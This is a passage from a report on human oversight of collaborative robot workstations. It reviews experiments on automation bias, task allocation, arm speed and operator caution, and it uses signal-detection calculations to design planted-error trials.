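Planted errors have to be rare, because an operator who meets one every few minutes will be more alert than usual. Six in a shift of 650 parts is just under 1%. With 12 operators, there would be 72 errors for each version of the station. If operators caught 60% of them with one version and 80% with another, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The real margin would be wider, because one inattentive operator may miss all six. A trial of this size could detect a large improvement but not one of 10 points. Adding operators or shifts would narrow the margin while keeping planted errors rare.

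The test should also include some unusual but good choices by the robot, to check whether operators leave them alone. The workload should vary too, because an operator who copes on a quiet day may miss errors on a busy one. *Evaluating levels of automation in human–robot collaboration at different workload levels* describes an assembly experiment with 80 participants, two levels of automation and four levels of workload. The company should tell operators that some errors will be deliberate, but not when, and should keep individual scores from their supervisors.

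### What 600 safe handovers prove

Suppose the first 600 handovers pass without an injury. If the true chance of injury per handover is p, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰. This probability falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/600) ≈ 0.5%.

The result is therefore still consistent, at 95% confidence, with an injury rate as high as about one in 200 handovers. At 650 handovers a day, that would be about three injuries a day, which no factory would tolerate. For any trial without injuries, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of handovers.

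A longer trial could still leave a high injury rate possible. Twelve operators working one shift with each of the three versions would complete 36 shifts and 23,400 handovers. If nobody got hurt, the factory could rule out an injury rate above one in 7,800 handovers, but that rate would still mean an average of one injury every 12 working days. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million handovers without an injury, or more than 18 years at 250 working days a year. These calculations also assume that every handover carries the same risk, independent of the others. Six hundred handovers to one careful operator on one afternoon don't meet that assumption, so they are weaker evidence than the formula implies.

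A trial of this kind cannot replace the risk assessment and the validated limits, which must make the station safe before the trial begins. It can still reveal problems early. If near misses or protective stops become more frequent when operators get a new control, the integrator should find out why before anyone else uses the control.

### Who should divide the work?

Gombolay and colleagues studied how much control people should have over who does which task. They recruited 24 people around a university campus. Each participant worked with a human assistant and a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, to fetch and build eight Lego kits. In one trial, the participant allocated all the tasks. In another, the participant chose their own tasks and the robot allocated the rest. In the third, the robot allocated all the tasks. The robot decided the order of the tasks in every trial.

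| Who allocated the tasks | Time to plan | Time to assemble |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 s | 582 s |
| Participant and robot | 108 s | 564 s |
| Robot | 30 s | 520 s |

The robot planned faster, and its plans took less time to carry out. Participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it allocated everything, although the researchers had expected people to prefer partial control.

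When participants had a choice, they also gave themselves 11% to 12% more work than the robot would have given them. In a second experiment, a person replaced the robot, and participants who chose only their own tasks took on about 11% less work than that person would have assigned them. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how long they will need and overestimate how long others will need, perhaps more so when the other is a robot. An operator at a shared station might therefore take on too many lifts even without pressure from the supervisor.

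This is weaker evidence against operator control than it looks, because it concerns a different kind of control. Participants had to allocate 16 subtasks on paper while keeping to deadlines and sharing work areas, and software is better at such calculations. In all three trials the goal was to finish quickly, and nobody had an objective override to change it. The robot's plans were also close to the best possible, so there was little to correct. Some participants proposed an arrangement that would have been the most interesting to test, in which the robot assigns the tasks and a person can override it when bored or overwhelmed.

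The participants were students and young professionals whose jobs were not at stake, and they worked with the robot for a single 90-minute session. Most of the experienced factory workers in Schmidbauer's trial preferred to choose their tasks.

Van Dijk, Baltrusch and colleagues (2023) reached a conclusion more favourable to operators in *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload*. Their 20 participants, with an average age of 39, placed coloured tiles in one row of a board while a two-armed cobot filled the opposite row. Each participant worked in three ways:

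- The participant led, choosing which slot to fill next, and the robot placed a matching tile.
- The robot led and worked one tile ahead, so the participant never had to wait.
- The robot led but waited for the participant before it placed its next tile.

The arm moved at the same speed throughout, and everyone had 90 seconds per board. When participants led, they rated the work as less demanding on all five workload measures than when the faster-paced robot led. They were also quicker, taking 6.8 seconds per tile instead of 7.5. When the robot waited, they took 8.5 seconds per tile but felt less mental demand and time pressure than at the faster pace.

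Choosing the next slot is a tiny amount of control, so its large effect is surprising. Part of the effect may have arisen because participants who led did not need to watch the robot, whereas those who followed had to check the position and colour of its last tile. Ratings of physical demand also fell, although the physical work was the same, which suggests that a general impression of the task influenced all the ratings.

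Van Dijk and colleagues attribute the conflict with the Lego experiment to the large amount of time the robot saved people there. The difficulty of the choice probably matters too. Picking the next slot takes almost no thought, while allocating all the Lego tasks took participants about five minutes. If so, a workstation should leave operators the choices that are easy for them and hard for the robot, such as whether a height is comfortable, and leave the calculations to the planner.

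### What people did with more control

*Operators and their human–robot interdependencies* (Wolffgramm, Corporaal and Groen, 2025) describes the published experiment closest to the trial proposed above. Forty Dutch students, most of them on technical courses, assembled five customised computer keyboards by hand and then five with a cobot. The cobot could fetch the keyboard, scan its barcode, lay out the 40 keys and inspect the result. Each keyboard had to be ready within seven and a half minutes.

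The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups with different amounts of control. They also planted an error by programming the cobot to collect three faulty keys. Students passed if they left the faulty keys alone on at least two of three occasions. The table excludes keyboards and students with missing data.

| What students could do | Keyboards finished faster than by hand | Students who passed the error test |
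|---|---|---|
| Pause the cobot | 16 of 75 (21%) | 6 of 15 |
| Also change its speed and its tasks | 28 of 64 (44%) | 4 of 11 |
| Also edit its program | 21 of 59 (36%) | 8 of 11 |

The first group had only what this report calls an action override. Only three of the 15 members paused the cobot, once or twice each, and ten said afterwards that pausing alone was far too limited. Many assumed that the cobot's output was correct and let their attention wander.

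In the second group, 12 of 13 students made the cobot faster. They then had to keep up with it, and most of them missed its errors. Wolffgramm and colleagues conclude that students used their control mainly to save time and made their own work harder to sustain. Despite the extra speed, the number of keyboards finished on time and without errors stayed the same in the second group and fell by 9% in the third.

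This result gives reason to doubt that an objective override will reduce strain. The students could see a timer but had nothing that showed strain. They also worked with the cobot for only 45 minutes, so they had little reason to protect their shoulders. Operators who have to return the next day have more reason to do so, but they also have output targets. The decision-rights table for the lifting station offers some protection, because it lets operators raise the weight the cobot gives to posture but not lower it below the default. Displaying the minutes spent in poor postures next to the count of finished parts would also help.

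The third group's score on the error test is harder to interpret. Students who studied the program may have stayed more alert, but some of them found and deleted the command that collected the faulty keys. The cobot then made no more errors for them to catch, so the score is not a reliable measure of attention. The deletion may be the experiment's best result as a test of an objective override, because those students removed the cause instead of dealing with each faulty key. A factory trial should record attention and overrides separately.

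The groups were also very small. If two groups of 11 were alike, chance would produce a gap as large as 8 against 4 about one time in five.

Nine of the 12 students in the third group asked for help with editing the program, 22 times in all. Two changed it without help, and their cobots left out keys or halted in unexpected places. Half the group changed nothing, and several of them blamed the deadline. A menu of tested settings avoids such faulty programs, but operators also need time to use it without this counting against their output.

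### Watching a robot that is usually right

Automation bias is a particular danger when a system rarely fails, because checking it then seems pointless. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an experiment in which 42 students looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and the others worked after a robot that had apparently inspected the boards and marked the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the images, then missed five in the last quarter. On average, students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five, and students who worked alone found 4.2.

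Both groups examined almost the whole surface of each board and took their time, so a supervisor would have thought both were diligent. But the students with the robot apparently looked at the defects without paying full attention. A factory that checks its oversight by recording how long operators inspect each part, or where they look, could therefore miss this problem. It can detect the problem by planting errors and checking whether operators catch them.

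Automation bias reduced the value of the human check, but the robot and the student together probably still did better than the student alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and together with the students it found about 94. The students who worked alone found 84% of the five defects the robot missed. If they found the same share of all 96, which is an assumption, they found about 81. The combined result may be good enough if the robot misses five scratched boards, but not if it misses five cracked brake parts.

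The evidence is also mixed. In an earlier experiment described in the same paper, people filled gift bags with coloured cotton balls, alone or with a partner. Working with a robot made no difference to how many bags they filled or how many mistakes they made, though they tended to report less effort. In the circuit-board experiment, the students never worked directly with the robot, which only pretended to photograph the boards. Cymek, one of the researchers, says in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* that the effect still needs to be tested in real workplaces, with skilled workers who routinely work with robots.

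Tired operators present a further difficulty. In *Effect of Cognitive Fatigue, Operator Sex, and Robot Assistance on Task Performance*, Hopko, Khurana and colleagues (2021) had 16 people polish metal with a cobot that gave them different amounts of help. The researchers first tired the participants with a demanding hour-long memory task. More help from the robot made the work more accurate and efficient, though not more precise, according to the university news site Texas A&M Today (2021). Engineering News' *Battling fatigue* (2021) reports that the extra help also allowed people to recover from mental fatigue.

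But the researchers warned that higher levels of automation could reduce situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what will happen next, and that this could compromise safety. Automation that lets a tired operator rest may therefore also leave them less ready to step in. In a factory trial, some of the planted errors should come in the last hour of the shift, when operators are tired and the cobot is doing most of the work.

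### Evidence from outside the factory

Much of the research on human oversight concerns decisions that people make at a screen. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the broadest summary, is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. The combination tended to beat both when people outperformed the system, but when the system was better, people's involvement tended to make its results worse.

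This fits the cobot experiments fairly well. The robot was better at allocating Lego tasks, and people's involvement slowed the team down. An operator is better at judging whether a handover is comfortable, so combining operator and robot judgment should help more there. None of the cobot experiments described here tested that directly.

The largest experiment on fairness comes from the European Commission's research centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of job or loan applicants, with pay based on how well a chosen applicant had performed. A third decided alone, a third had recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality,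 and the rest had recommendations from a "generic" system that favoured men and Germans.

The researchers had told the professionals with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they still followed it as often as the others followed the fair system.

The professionals did not follow either system closely. Even when a system clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from a machine, rather than automation bias. The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), says that people followed both systems equally but omits how rarely they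 did so, so a reader could easily conclude that professionals do whatever an AI system recommends.

Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Professionals favoured women when they decided alone, men when they used the generic system, and neither when they used the fair one. The fair system did not remove the nationality bias. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

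How far these results apply to a cobot depends on how the operator finds out that something is wrong.

| What goes wrong | How the operator finds out |
|---|---|
| A part arrives too high | Sees and feels it at once |
| The robot puts a faulty part on the pallet | Only by checking the part |
| One worker gets most of the heavy lifts | Only from the totals over several days |
| A posture causes injury after months | Slowly, and perhaps too late |
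| A new setting makes the next shift's work harder | Only if a colleague mentions it |

An operator learns within a minute whether a new handover height is an improvement, and gets a sore shoulder if it is not, whereas a recruiter may never learn whether a rejected applicant would have done better. Operators are therefore probably much better at correcting a height than the screen-based research suggests.

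When the planner divides parts unfairly between colleagues, each allocation looks reasonable by itself, as each choice between two applicants did, and the bias shows only in the totals. The station should display those totals, because a warning that the planner might be unfair is unlikely to help much. The conflict of interest also applies here. Operators who think their supervisor cares only about output may leave an unfair rule in place even when they notice it and have the right to change it.

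### How thin the cobot evidence is

The experiments with the Lego kits, tiles, keyboards, circuit boards and metal polishing had 142 participants in total, not counting the Lego teams without a robot. At least 88 were students. The virtual-reality and gearbox experiments on giving feedback to robots also took place outside a factory. Schmidbauer's 25 workers are a rare exception, but they tried the station only briefly.

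None of these experiments compared all three kinds of override or let people change the weight of one goal against another. None followed strain or the division of work over several weeks. Several used outcomes that are easy to collect in an hour, such as workload ratings, but these may change once the novelty wears off.

The evidence is good enough to reject a workstation that gives operators only a pause button and assumes they will catch its errors. It also supports letting operators make small, easy choices about the order and timing of their work, mainly because such choices make the work feel less demanding. It is still unclear whether control over the robot's goals reduces strain, and the keyboard experiment suggests that such control could increase it under time pressure.

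### Checklists or trials

The AI Act requires effective human oversight but leaves open what counts as evidence of it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has heard about automation bias, has received training and has a stop button. Or testers could have overseers monitor the system for a set time and record whether they notice its errors, step in when necessary and override the decisions that need overriding.

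Checklists are inexpensive, and auditors already know how to use them, but oversight can fail even when every item is satisfied. In the Commission's experiment, for example, participants had a clear warning and could reject any recommendation, yet the discriminatory system still influenced their choices.

Trials measure whether oversight works, but Langer and colleagues list several difficulties with them. Trials are expensive and need people who know how to run experiments. Their results may not apply to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat them or whether every software update requires a new one. Some requirements, such as fairness, also have no agreed right answer. Small companies would struggle most. Yet without testable standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. Langer and colleagues suggest combining trials with checklists, for instance by adding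 a trial where a checklist leaves the result unclear.

Such a trial is unusually easy to run at a cobot workstation. The same handover happens hundreds of times a day, so data accumulate quickly. The right height is a number in centimetres, and the integrator can plant an error by changing it. Testing fairness requires a formula, but the factory has to choose one anyway before the planner can use it. The trial with 12 operators would take 36 shifts. The line would still produce parts during those shifts, but someone would have to design the test and analyse the results.

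A checklist is enough for facts that an auditor can establish by looking, such as whether the stop button works from both sides of the bench or whether the supervisor may change an allocation without asking the production manager. Only a trial can show whether operators notice, under normal working conditions, that the robot has started to deliver parts too high. Whether or not the law requires a trial, the factory would want the result before relying on operators to correct the planner's mistakes.

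## Recognising and reducing conservative bias in operators' judgement

Conservative bias is the tendency to prefer robot behaviour that is slower, more distant or more familiar than the evidence and the consequences of error justify. A trial with planted errors may show that operators catch the robot's mistakes but also override its good choices. An operator at the lifting station who always runs the arm at half speed may be protecting their fingers or may just be used to a slow arm. Slowness alone is not a bias, so somebody has to show that the evidence and the consequences of error don't justify it, which can be difficult.

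### Four meanings of "conservative"

People use the word for at least four habits, which have different causes and call for different remedies.

| Habit | At the lifting station | What would show that it is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping on weak evidence | The operator halts the arm at an odd click | The stops cost more than the harm they prevent |
| Changing one's mind too little | The operator still expects trouble after a month of smooth handovers | The station's record supports a much lower estimate of the risk |
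| Preferring the familiar setting | The operator keeps the arm at 0.5 m/s because it has always run at 0.5 m/s | Operators who start at a faster speed prefer that one |
| Wanting a robot more cautious than oneself | The operator reaches quickly but wants the arm to move slowly | Perhaps nothing, because it may be a reasonable preference |

In signal detection theory, the standard account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, a "conservative" person is one who says "yes" less readily. Heeger, in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of radiologists looking for tumours. The conservative ones say "no tumour" more often, so they miss more tumours but cause fewer unnecessary operations. At a cobot, "yes" means "this is dangerous, stop", so the theory would call an operator who stops at every odd click liberal and one who hardly ever stops conservative. "Cautious" is a clearer word for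 the operator who stops readily.

Psychologists who study belief use "conservative" in the second sense. Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, compared how far people change their opinions with how far they should under Bayes's theorem, the formal rule for revising probabilities. People changed their opinions in the right direction but not far enough, and needed two to five observations to change them as much as one should have.

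Suppose an operator thinks a new, faster setting is equally likely to be smooth or troublesome, and a shift without trouble is twice as likely if the setting is smooth. After three such shifts the odds are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, so the operator should be 89% sure that the setting is smooth. An operator who needs three shifts to change their odds as much as one shift should will have reached only 2 to 1, or 67%, and will take nine shifts to reach 89%. The same bias slows the loss of confidence, so an operator who trusts the arm will be just as slow to notice that it has become worse.

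More recently, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021, *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*) showed 500 people signals of 16 strengths and found that they underreacted to strong signals but overreacted to weak ones. Their fitted formula implies that evidence that should make someone 90% sure makes them about 83% sure, while people treat very weak evidence as twice as strong as it is. Participants also gave too little weight to the number of signals. The researchers found a similar pattern in betting and financial markets, where people had real money at stake.

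If operators behave in the same way, one person can have both of the first two habits, stopping the robot for an odd click that means almost nothing and taking too little reassurance from hundreds of smooth handovers. But the same person may also worry too little about a strong sign of danger, such as an arm that visibly brakes late.

The best evidence for the fourth habit concerns cars. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 students drove in a simulator and later returned as passengers. They rated an aggressive style, a defensive style, another participant's driving and their own, without knowing that their own was among them. On average, they preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own.

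The participants did not realise they were choosing a style less aggressive than their own. In each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% misidentified their own style. The preference for a less aggressive style was significant in two of the four tasks, and in another the participants on average chose a style slightly more aggressive than their own. Basu and colleagues point out that people prefer lower speeds when someone else is in control. This seems sensible, because a passenger can't see what the driver is about to do, just as an operator can't see what the arm is about to do.

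### When is caution an error?

Signal detection theory gives a way to calculate how readily an operator should stop the arm. In an illustrative example, one cycle in 1,000 is hazardous, and a missed hazard is 500 times as bad as a needless stop.

The operator gets an impression of danger from the arm's sound, speed and path. In harmless cycles this impression averages −1 and in hazardous ones +1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The gap between the averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and expresses how well the operator can tell the two apart. Here it is 2. The operator stops the arm whenever the impression exceeds some criterion, c. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the rule for the best criterion from the odds and the costs:

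1. **Odds.** There are 999 harmless cycles for every hazardous one.
2. **Costs.** A needless stop costs 1/500 as much as a miss. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 999/500, or about 2. The operator should therefore stop only if the impression is at least twice as likely in a hazardous cycle as in a harmless one.
3. **Criterion.** The best criterion is the natural logarithm of that number divided by d′, so c = 0.69/2 ≈ 0.35. (This puts zero halfway between the two averages. Textbooks that put zero at the harmless average would give 1.35.)
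4. **Needless stops.** A criterion of 0.35 lies 1.35 standard deviations above the harmless average. About 8.8% of harmless cycles exceed it, which makes 88 needless stops and a cost of 88.
5. **Misses.** The criterion lies 0.65 standard deviations below the hazardous average, so the operator misses 25.8% of hazards. The expected cost is 0.258 × 500 = 129.
6. **Total.** The expected cost is 88 + 129 = 217 per 1,000 cycles.

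An operator with a criterion of −0.5 stops more readily. This threshold is only 0.5 standard deviations above the harmless average, so 30.9% of harmless cycles exceed it and the operator makes 308 needless stops. The operator misses only 6.7% of hazards, at an expected cost of 33. The total cost is about 342, so this operator is too cautious.

That verdict depends on the cost of a miss. If a miss costs 5,000, the number in the second step becomes 999/5,000 ≈ 0.2. Its logarithm is −1.61, so the best criterion is −1.61/2 ≈ −0.8, and an operator with the same habits is not cautious enough.

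| Criterion | Needless stops per 1,000 cycles | Hazards missed | Expected cost if a miss costs 500 | Expected cost if a miss costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 88 | 25.8% | **217** | 1,378 |
| −0.5 | 308 | 6.7% | 342 | 642 |
| −0.8 | 420 | 3.6% | 438 | **600** |

An operator with a criterion of −0.5 would be exactly right if a miss were as bad as about 2,700 needless stops. If the factory isn't sure how bad a miss is, −0.5 is also a safer choice than 0.35. Using −0.5 adds 125 units of loss over the best criterion if a miss is as bad as 500 needless stops, whereas using 0.35 adds 778 if a miss is as bad as 5,000.

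If a needless stop takes five seconds, 500 of them take about 42 minutes and 5,000 take about seven hours. A missed hazard that loses 42 minutes of production is a jammed gripper or a dropped part. A crushed finger is far worse, and at any plausible weighting of that injury the operator at −0.5 is not too cautious. The calculation can therefore help a factory with stops that protect parts and machinery. Where someone could get hurt, the operator should be free to stop the arm without having to justify the decision.

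### Why counting needless stops is not enough

Nobody stops a real arm in a third of its cycles, so real operators must be better than this one at telling harmless cycles from hazardous ones. Suppose the planted-error trial shows that operators stop in 80% of hazardous cycles and 1% of harmless ones. On a bell curve, these shares correspond to 0.84 and −2.33 standard deviations. The trial's estimates are then

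d′ = 0.84 − (−2.33) = 3.17 and c = −(0.84 − 2.33)/2 ≈ 0.74.

With a miss set at 500, the best criterion for these operators is 0.69/3.17 ≈ 0.22. Their own criterion is higher, so they stop too rarely. Each of them makes six or seven needless stops in a shift of 650 parts, and would make about 23 at the best criterion. A supervisor would probably complain about even six or seven.

Counting needless stops gives a supervisor only part of the information needed to judge whether operators are too cautious. Heeger makes the same point with a review of 10,000 medical cases, in which doctors had handled 100 very badly and only 20 of those had led to lawsuits. Whether patients sue too rarely also depends on how many sued over the 9,900 cases that doctors had handled well. Similarly, the factory needs to count both the hazards operators missed and the harmless cycles they stopped. Six planted errors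 in a shift are too few to judge one person, so the factory should pool the results across operators.

Laboratory research on decisions doesn't settle which way operators are likely to err. The best criterion in the example can also be written as the logarithm of the odds minus the logarithm of the cost of a miss, divided by d′:

c = (6.91 − 6.21)/2 = 0.35.

*Prior information differentially affects discrimination decisions and subjective confidence reports* reports three experiments in which people gave too little weight to the known likelihood of each answer. An operator who gave the rarity of hazards three-quarters of its proper weight would be too cautious, using 5.18 instead of 6.91 and ending up at −0.52.

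But people also respond weakly to costs and rewards. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* describes an experiment in which participants shifted their criterion less in response to rewards than to information about which answer was likelier, although the best shift was the same in both cases. The researchers suspect that people care more about being right than about maximising their gains. If the operator also gave the cost of a miss only half its weight, the criterion would be (5.18 − 3.11)/2 ≈ 1.04, and the operator would miss about half of all hazards. Landy also notes that people are bad at choosing a criterion when one outcome is far more common than the other, as is normal beside a cobot.

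### What people report when the arm speeds up

Several experiments have measured how people feel about a robot arm's speed, size and distance. *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction* (Haney, Ammons and Choi, 2025) describes one in virtual reality. In it, 56 people who had worked in factories, warehouses or stockrooms picked up blue objects while an arm across the table picked up red ones. Each person did this 27 times, with three arm sizes, three speeds and three degrees of joint flexibility.

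| Arm speed | Fear (1 to 6) | Surprise (1 to 6) | Trust (0 to 100) | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° per second | 1.18 | 1.19 | 90.5 | 38.2 |
| 120° per second | 1.33 | 1.37 | 90.3 | 40.8 |
| 180° per second | 1.67 | 1.65 | 89.2 | 47.5 |

Fear and surprise rose significantly with speed, but even the fastest arm hardly frightened anyone, on a scale where 1 means "never". The largest arm was slightly more frightening than the smallest (1.44 against 1.35). Speed did not significantly affect how long people took or how fast they moved their hands. Fear, surprise and workload fell over the session, and trust rose. Haney and colleagues recommend slower arms where productivity allows. But their participants knew that a virtual arm could not hurt them, so a real arm would probably cause more fear.

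Studies with real robot arms show a similar pattern. Lutin, Elprama, Cornelis and colleagues (2024) had 25 people assemble parts with a YuMi, a small cobot made by ABB, at a low and a high speed. At the high speed, participants believed they could work faster and be more productive, but they also felt more stress and a higher workload. A preference for the low speed would therefore not have meant that they misunderstood its effect on productivity.

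*Do Speed and Proximity Affect Human-Robot Collaboration with an Industrial Robot Arm?* (Story, Webb and colleagues, 2022) tested speeds that the safety guidance allows. Eighty-three people fitted pipes with a cobot that moved at up to 150, 200 or 250 mm/s. Average workload was 12.6, 12.9 and 15.1 respectively, all towards the low end of the scale, so only the top speed made a noticeable difference. Frustration was highest at the slowest speed. Ten participants complained about it, and some began to read posters while they waited. A very slow arm can therefore create a hazard, because operators stop watching it.

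Operators may also be right that a faster arm makes their work worse, and slowing it is not a bias if they then make fewer mistakes. In *Beyond Physical Safety in Human–Robot Collaboration*, 25 people restocked shelves with a cobot at three speeds and two distances. High speed increased their error rate and the demand they felt, particularly when the arm was close. In the heart-rate experiment with packed boxes, people also made far more errors with the fastest robot.

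The evidence on distance is weaker. Distance alone had no significant overall effect in the shelf experiment, and Story and colleagues found that it had no effect on workload or trust. Their participants could move freely and leaned in when the robot kept a greater distance, which brought their heads about 10 cm closer to its base. If a factory moves the arm away to reassure people, they may move closer to it.

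In *ICHORD*, Fletcher describes trials at Cranfield University with a heavy industrial robot that ran at five speeds from 125 to 1,250 mm/s and stopped beside participants so that they could attach fittings to a pipe. Despite the robot's size, trust was in the good range at every speed and significantly lower only at the fastest. This suggests choosing a speed by raising it in steps and settling just below the point where trust begins to fall. But the participants stood behind a light curtain while the robot moved, so the result is weak evidence of how far people would trust an arm that moves within reach.

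### Familiarity changes what people prefer

An experiment from Turin is the most useful for a factory because it followed people's reactions as they gained experience. In *An experimental focus on learning effect and interaction quality in human–robot collaboration* (Gervasi, Mastrogiacomo and Franceschini, 2023), 42 people assembled a mechanical part with a small cobot in 12 configurations, in random order. The arm moved at up to 30°, 90° or 270° per second, and its workspace began 30 or 40 cm from the person's chest. In half the configurations, the person pressed a button when ready for the robot to continue, and in the rest it continued automatically after 25 seconds.

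At first, most participants were more comfortable with the low and medium speeds. By the end, most preferred the high speed and found the low one tedious. Skin conductance, a physical sign of stress, also fell over the session. If a factory had recorded people's preferred speeds after the first trial and kept using them, most people would soon have found the arm tedious.

Removing the button lowered safety ratings more than raising the speed did. In the fitted model, removing it multiplied the odds of a worse safety rating by about 3.7 under the baseline conditions, while going from the low to the high speed multiplied them by about 1.35. Without the button, participants also rated the robot as less helpful and the collaboration as less natural. Some of this faded with practice, and a few participants eventually preferred the automatic version because it saved them a step. An operator who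 complains about speed may therefore really want to decide when the arm moves, in which case slowing it down would not address the complaint.

The distance people preferred again depended mostly on the individual. Gervasi and colleagues warn that this may be because their cobot was small. The participants were 28 on average and spent one session with a predictable arm, so it is also unclear whether someone who has worked beside a slow robot for five years would change their mind as quickly.

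### No study has shown that operators are too cautious

The speed experiments show that people feel somewhat safer, calmer or less burdened when an arm moves slowly, and that some of this feeling fades with practice. They do not show that operators' overrides are too cautious. None of them did what would be needed to show this, which is to let operators override the robot, record which overrides were needless and which hazards the operators missed, and weigh the consequences of both.

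In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias matches their own*, Bartlett and McCarley (2018) used a points system to encourage a conservative, liberal or neutral bias in people searching simulated baggage. Some had an automated aid that tended to miss targets, and others had one that tended to raise false alarms. When a target was present, people responded faster with the aid that tended to miss, whatever bias the points had encouraged. They showed no sign of agreeing more with an aid that shared their bias.

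This result gives factories a reason not to expect an overcautious operator to work better with an alarm that has the same bias. It doesn't show whether operators are overcautious to begin with, because the researchers introduced the bias.

### The case for the cautious operator

A manager who sees an operator slow the arm will tend to compare the lost parts with the accident record, while the operator compares the few seconds the factory loses to a needless stop with the finger they could lose if the arm fails to stop. If the factory values the loss from a failed stop at 500 and the operator values it at 5,000, they can agree on every fact and still want different criteria. The factory's figure is the right one to use when the loss is a part, but when it is the operator's own hand, it is hard to see why anyone else's figure should count.

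Operators may also know about hazards that the integrator left out of the risk assessment, such as sleeves catching on the gripper, a floor that gets oily after lunch, or a new supplier's parts slipping. In the worked example, an operator at −0.5 would be exactly right if hazards occurred once in about 185 cycles instead of once in 1,000. Before calling such an operator biased, the factory should ask what they have seen, because the danger may be greater than the risk assessment estimated.

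Fear of robot arms has a basis in real accidents. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026) cites a count of 77 reported robot accidents between 2015 and 2024. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, with injuries that included amputations and fractures. The count doesn't show how dangerous a typical cobot is, because it includes other robots and omits the number of hours worked.

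Blame can also make caution rational. If, after every damaged part, a supervisor asks who failed to stop the arm but never asks about delays, operators will learn to stop it at the slightest doubt. Retraining the operators would not remove the cause, which is the factory's own rules.

### How a learning robot can become ever slower

An operator's cautious habit does little harm while it affects one handover at a time. It can do more harm when a robot learns from it, because people are more likely to correct an arm when its movement frightens them than when its slowness bores them. The robot then receives many requests to slow down and hardly any to speed up.

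As an illustration, suppose an operator's tolerance varies from day to day between 0.6 and 1.0 m/s, with every value in that range equally likely. Whenever the arm exceeds that day's limit, the operator slows it down to the limit, and the robot keeps the lower speed. The operator never asks for more speed on a good day, because a slow arm is merely dull. The average tolerance is 0.8 m/s, but after 20 days the expected speed is

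0.6 + 0.4/21 ≈ 0.62 m/s.

The robot has learned the setting the operator wanted on their most nervous day instead of the one they usually prefer. If several people share the setting, it drifts towards what the most nervous person wanted on their most nervous day. Operators may also get used to a slower arm, so that the original speed alarms them when someone restores it.

The loss of time is modest at the lifting station. Slowing the arm from 1.0 to 0.62 m/s adds about half a second to a 0.8 m movement, or just over five minutes over 650 lifts. On a line where the arm makes ten such movements per part, the same reduction would add almost an hour over 650 parts.

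The correction-learning rule does not itself guard against operators' conservative bias. The station's other rules help a little, because speed reductions expire when the operator leaves and the robot learns nothing from stops. But neither rule leads operators to request more speed, so the screen should occasionally offer a faster setting, within the validated limit, as well as a slower one.

Learning from demonstrations could instead make the robot not cautious enough. Basu and colleagues conclude that people can show a car their own driving style but may not be able to demonstrate the style they want it to use. A cobot that copied the speed of an operator's hands might therefore move faster than the operator wants, and it would need other kinds of feedback to detect this.

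### Pressure for output works the other way

Supervisors can also make operators less cautious than they should be. Suppose that in the first version of the worked example, where a miss costs 500 units, operators have to explain every stop, which raises the cost to them of a needless stop from 1 unit to 3. The best criterion for them becomes ln(3 × 999/500)/2 ≈ 0.9. They would then miss about 46% of hazards, compared with 26% before, even though the robot is unchanged and no one has told them to take risks.

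The speed experiments mostly left out this production pressure, since nobody's job depended on how many pipes or flanges they finished. The keyboard experiment came closer because it had a time limit, and students mainly used their control to save time, which suggests they had no strong preference for slow robots. In a factory with tight targets, too little caution may well be a more common problem than too much, and a campaign against excessive caution would make operators even less careful.

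### Remedies that leave the stop button alone

A factory with evidence that its operators are too cautious can choose from several remedies. All of them should leave operators free to stop the arm whenever they like, and none has been properly tested with operators at a real workstation.

The safest remedy is to make danger easier to recognise. Suppose that, in the worked example, a light showing where the arm will move next raises d′ from 2 to 3 while the operator's criterion stays at −0.5. Needless stops fall from 308 to 159, missed hazards fall from 6.7% to 2.3%, and the expected cost falls from 342 to 170. Without the light, even the best possible criterion only reduced the expected cost to 217.

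**Feedback on outcomes** could help operators learn which stops were needed. Once an operator stops the arm, nobody sees what it would have done, so a needless stop feels just like a useful one. If the station records the planned path and the position of the operator's hands, the screen could show afterwards that the arm would have passed 35 cm away. It could also show running totals of handovers, near misses and late stops, so that operators don't have to combine the evidence themselves. Edwards attributes much of people's slowness to change their minds to difficulty in combining observations that they understand well enough individually. In the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, participants with more practice made smaller errors with both weak and strong signals, which is mildly encouraging.

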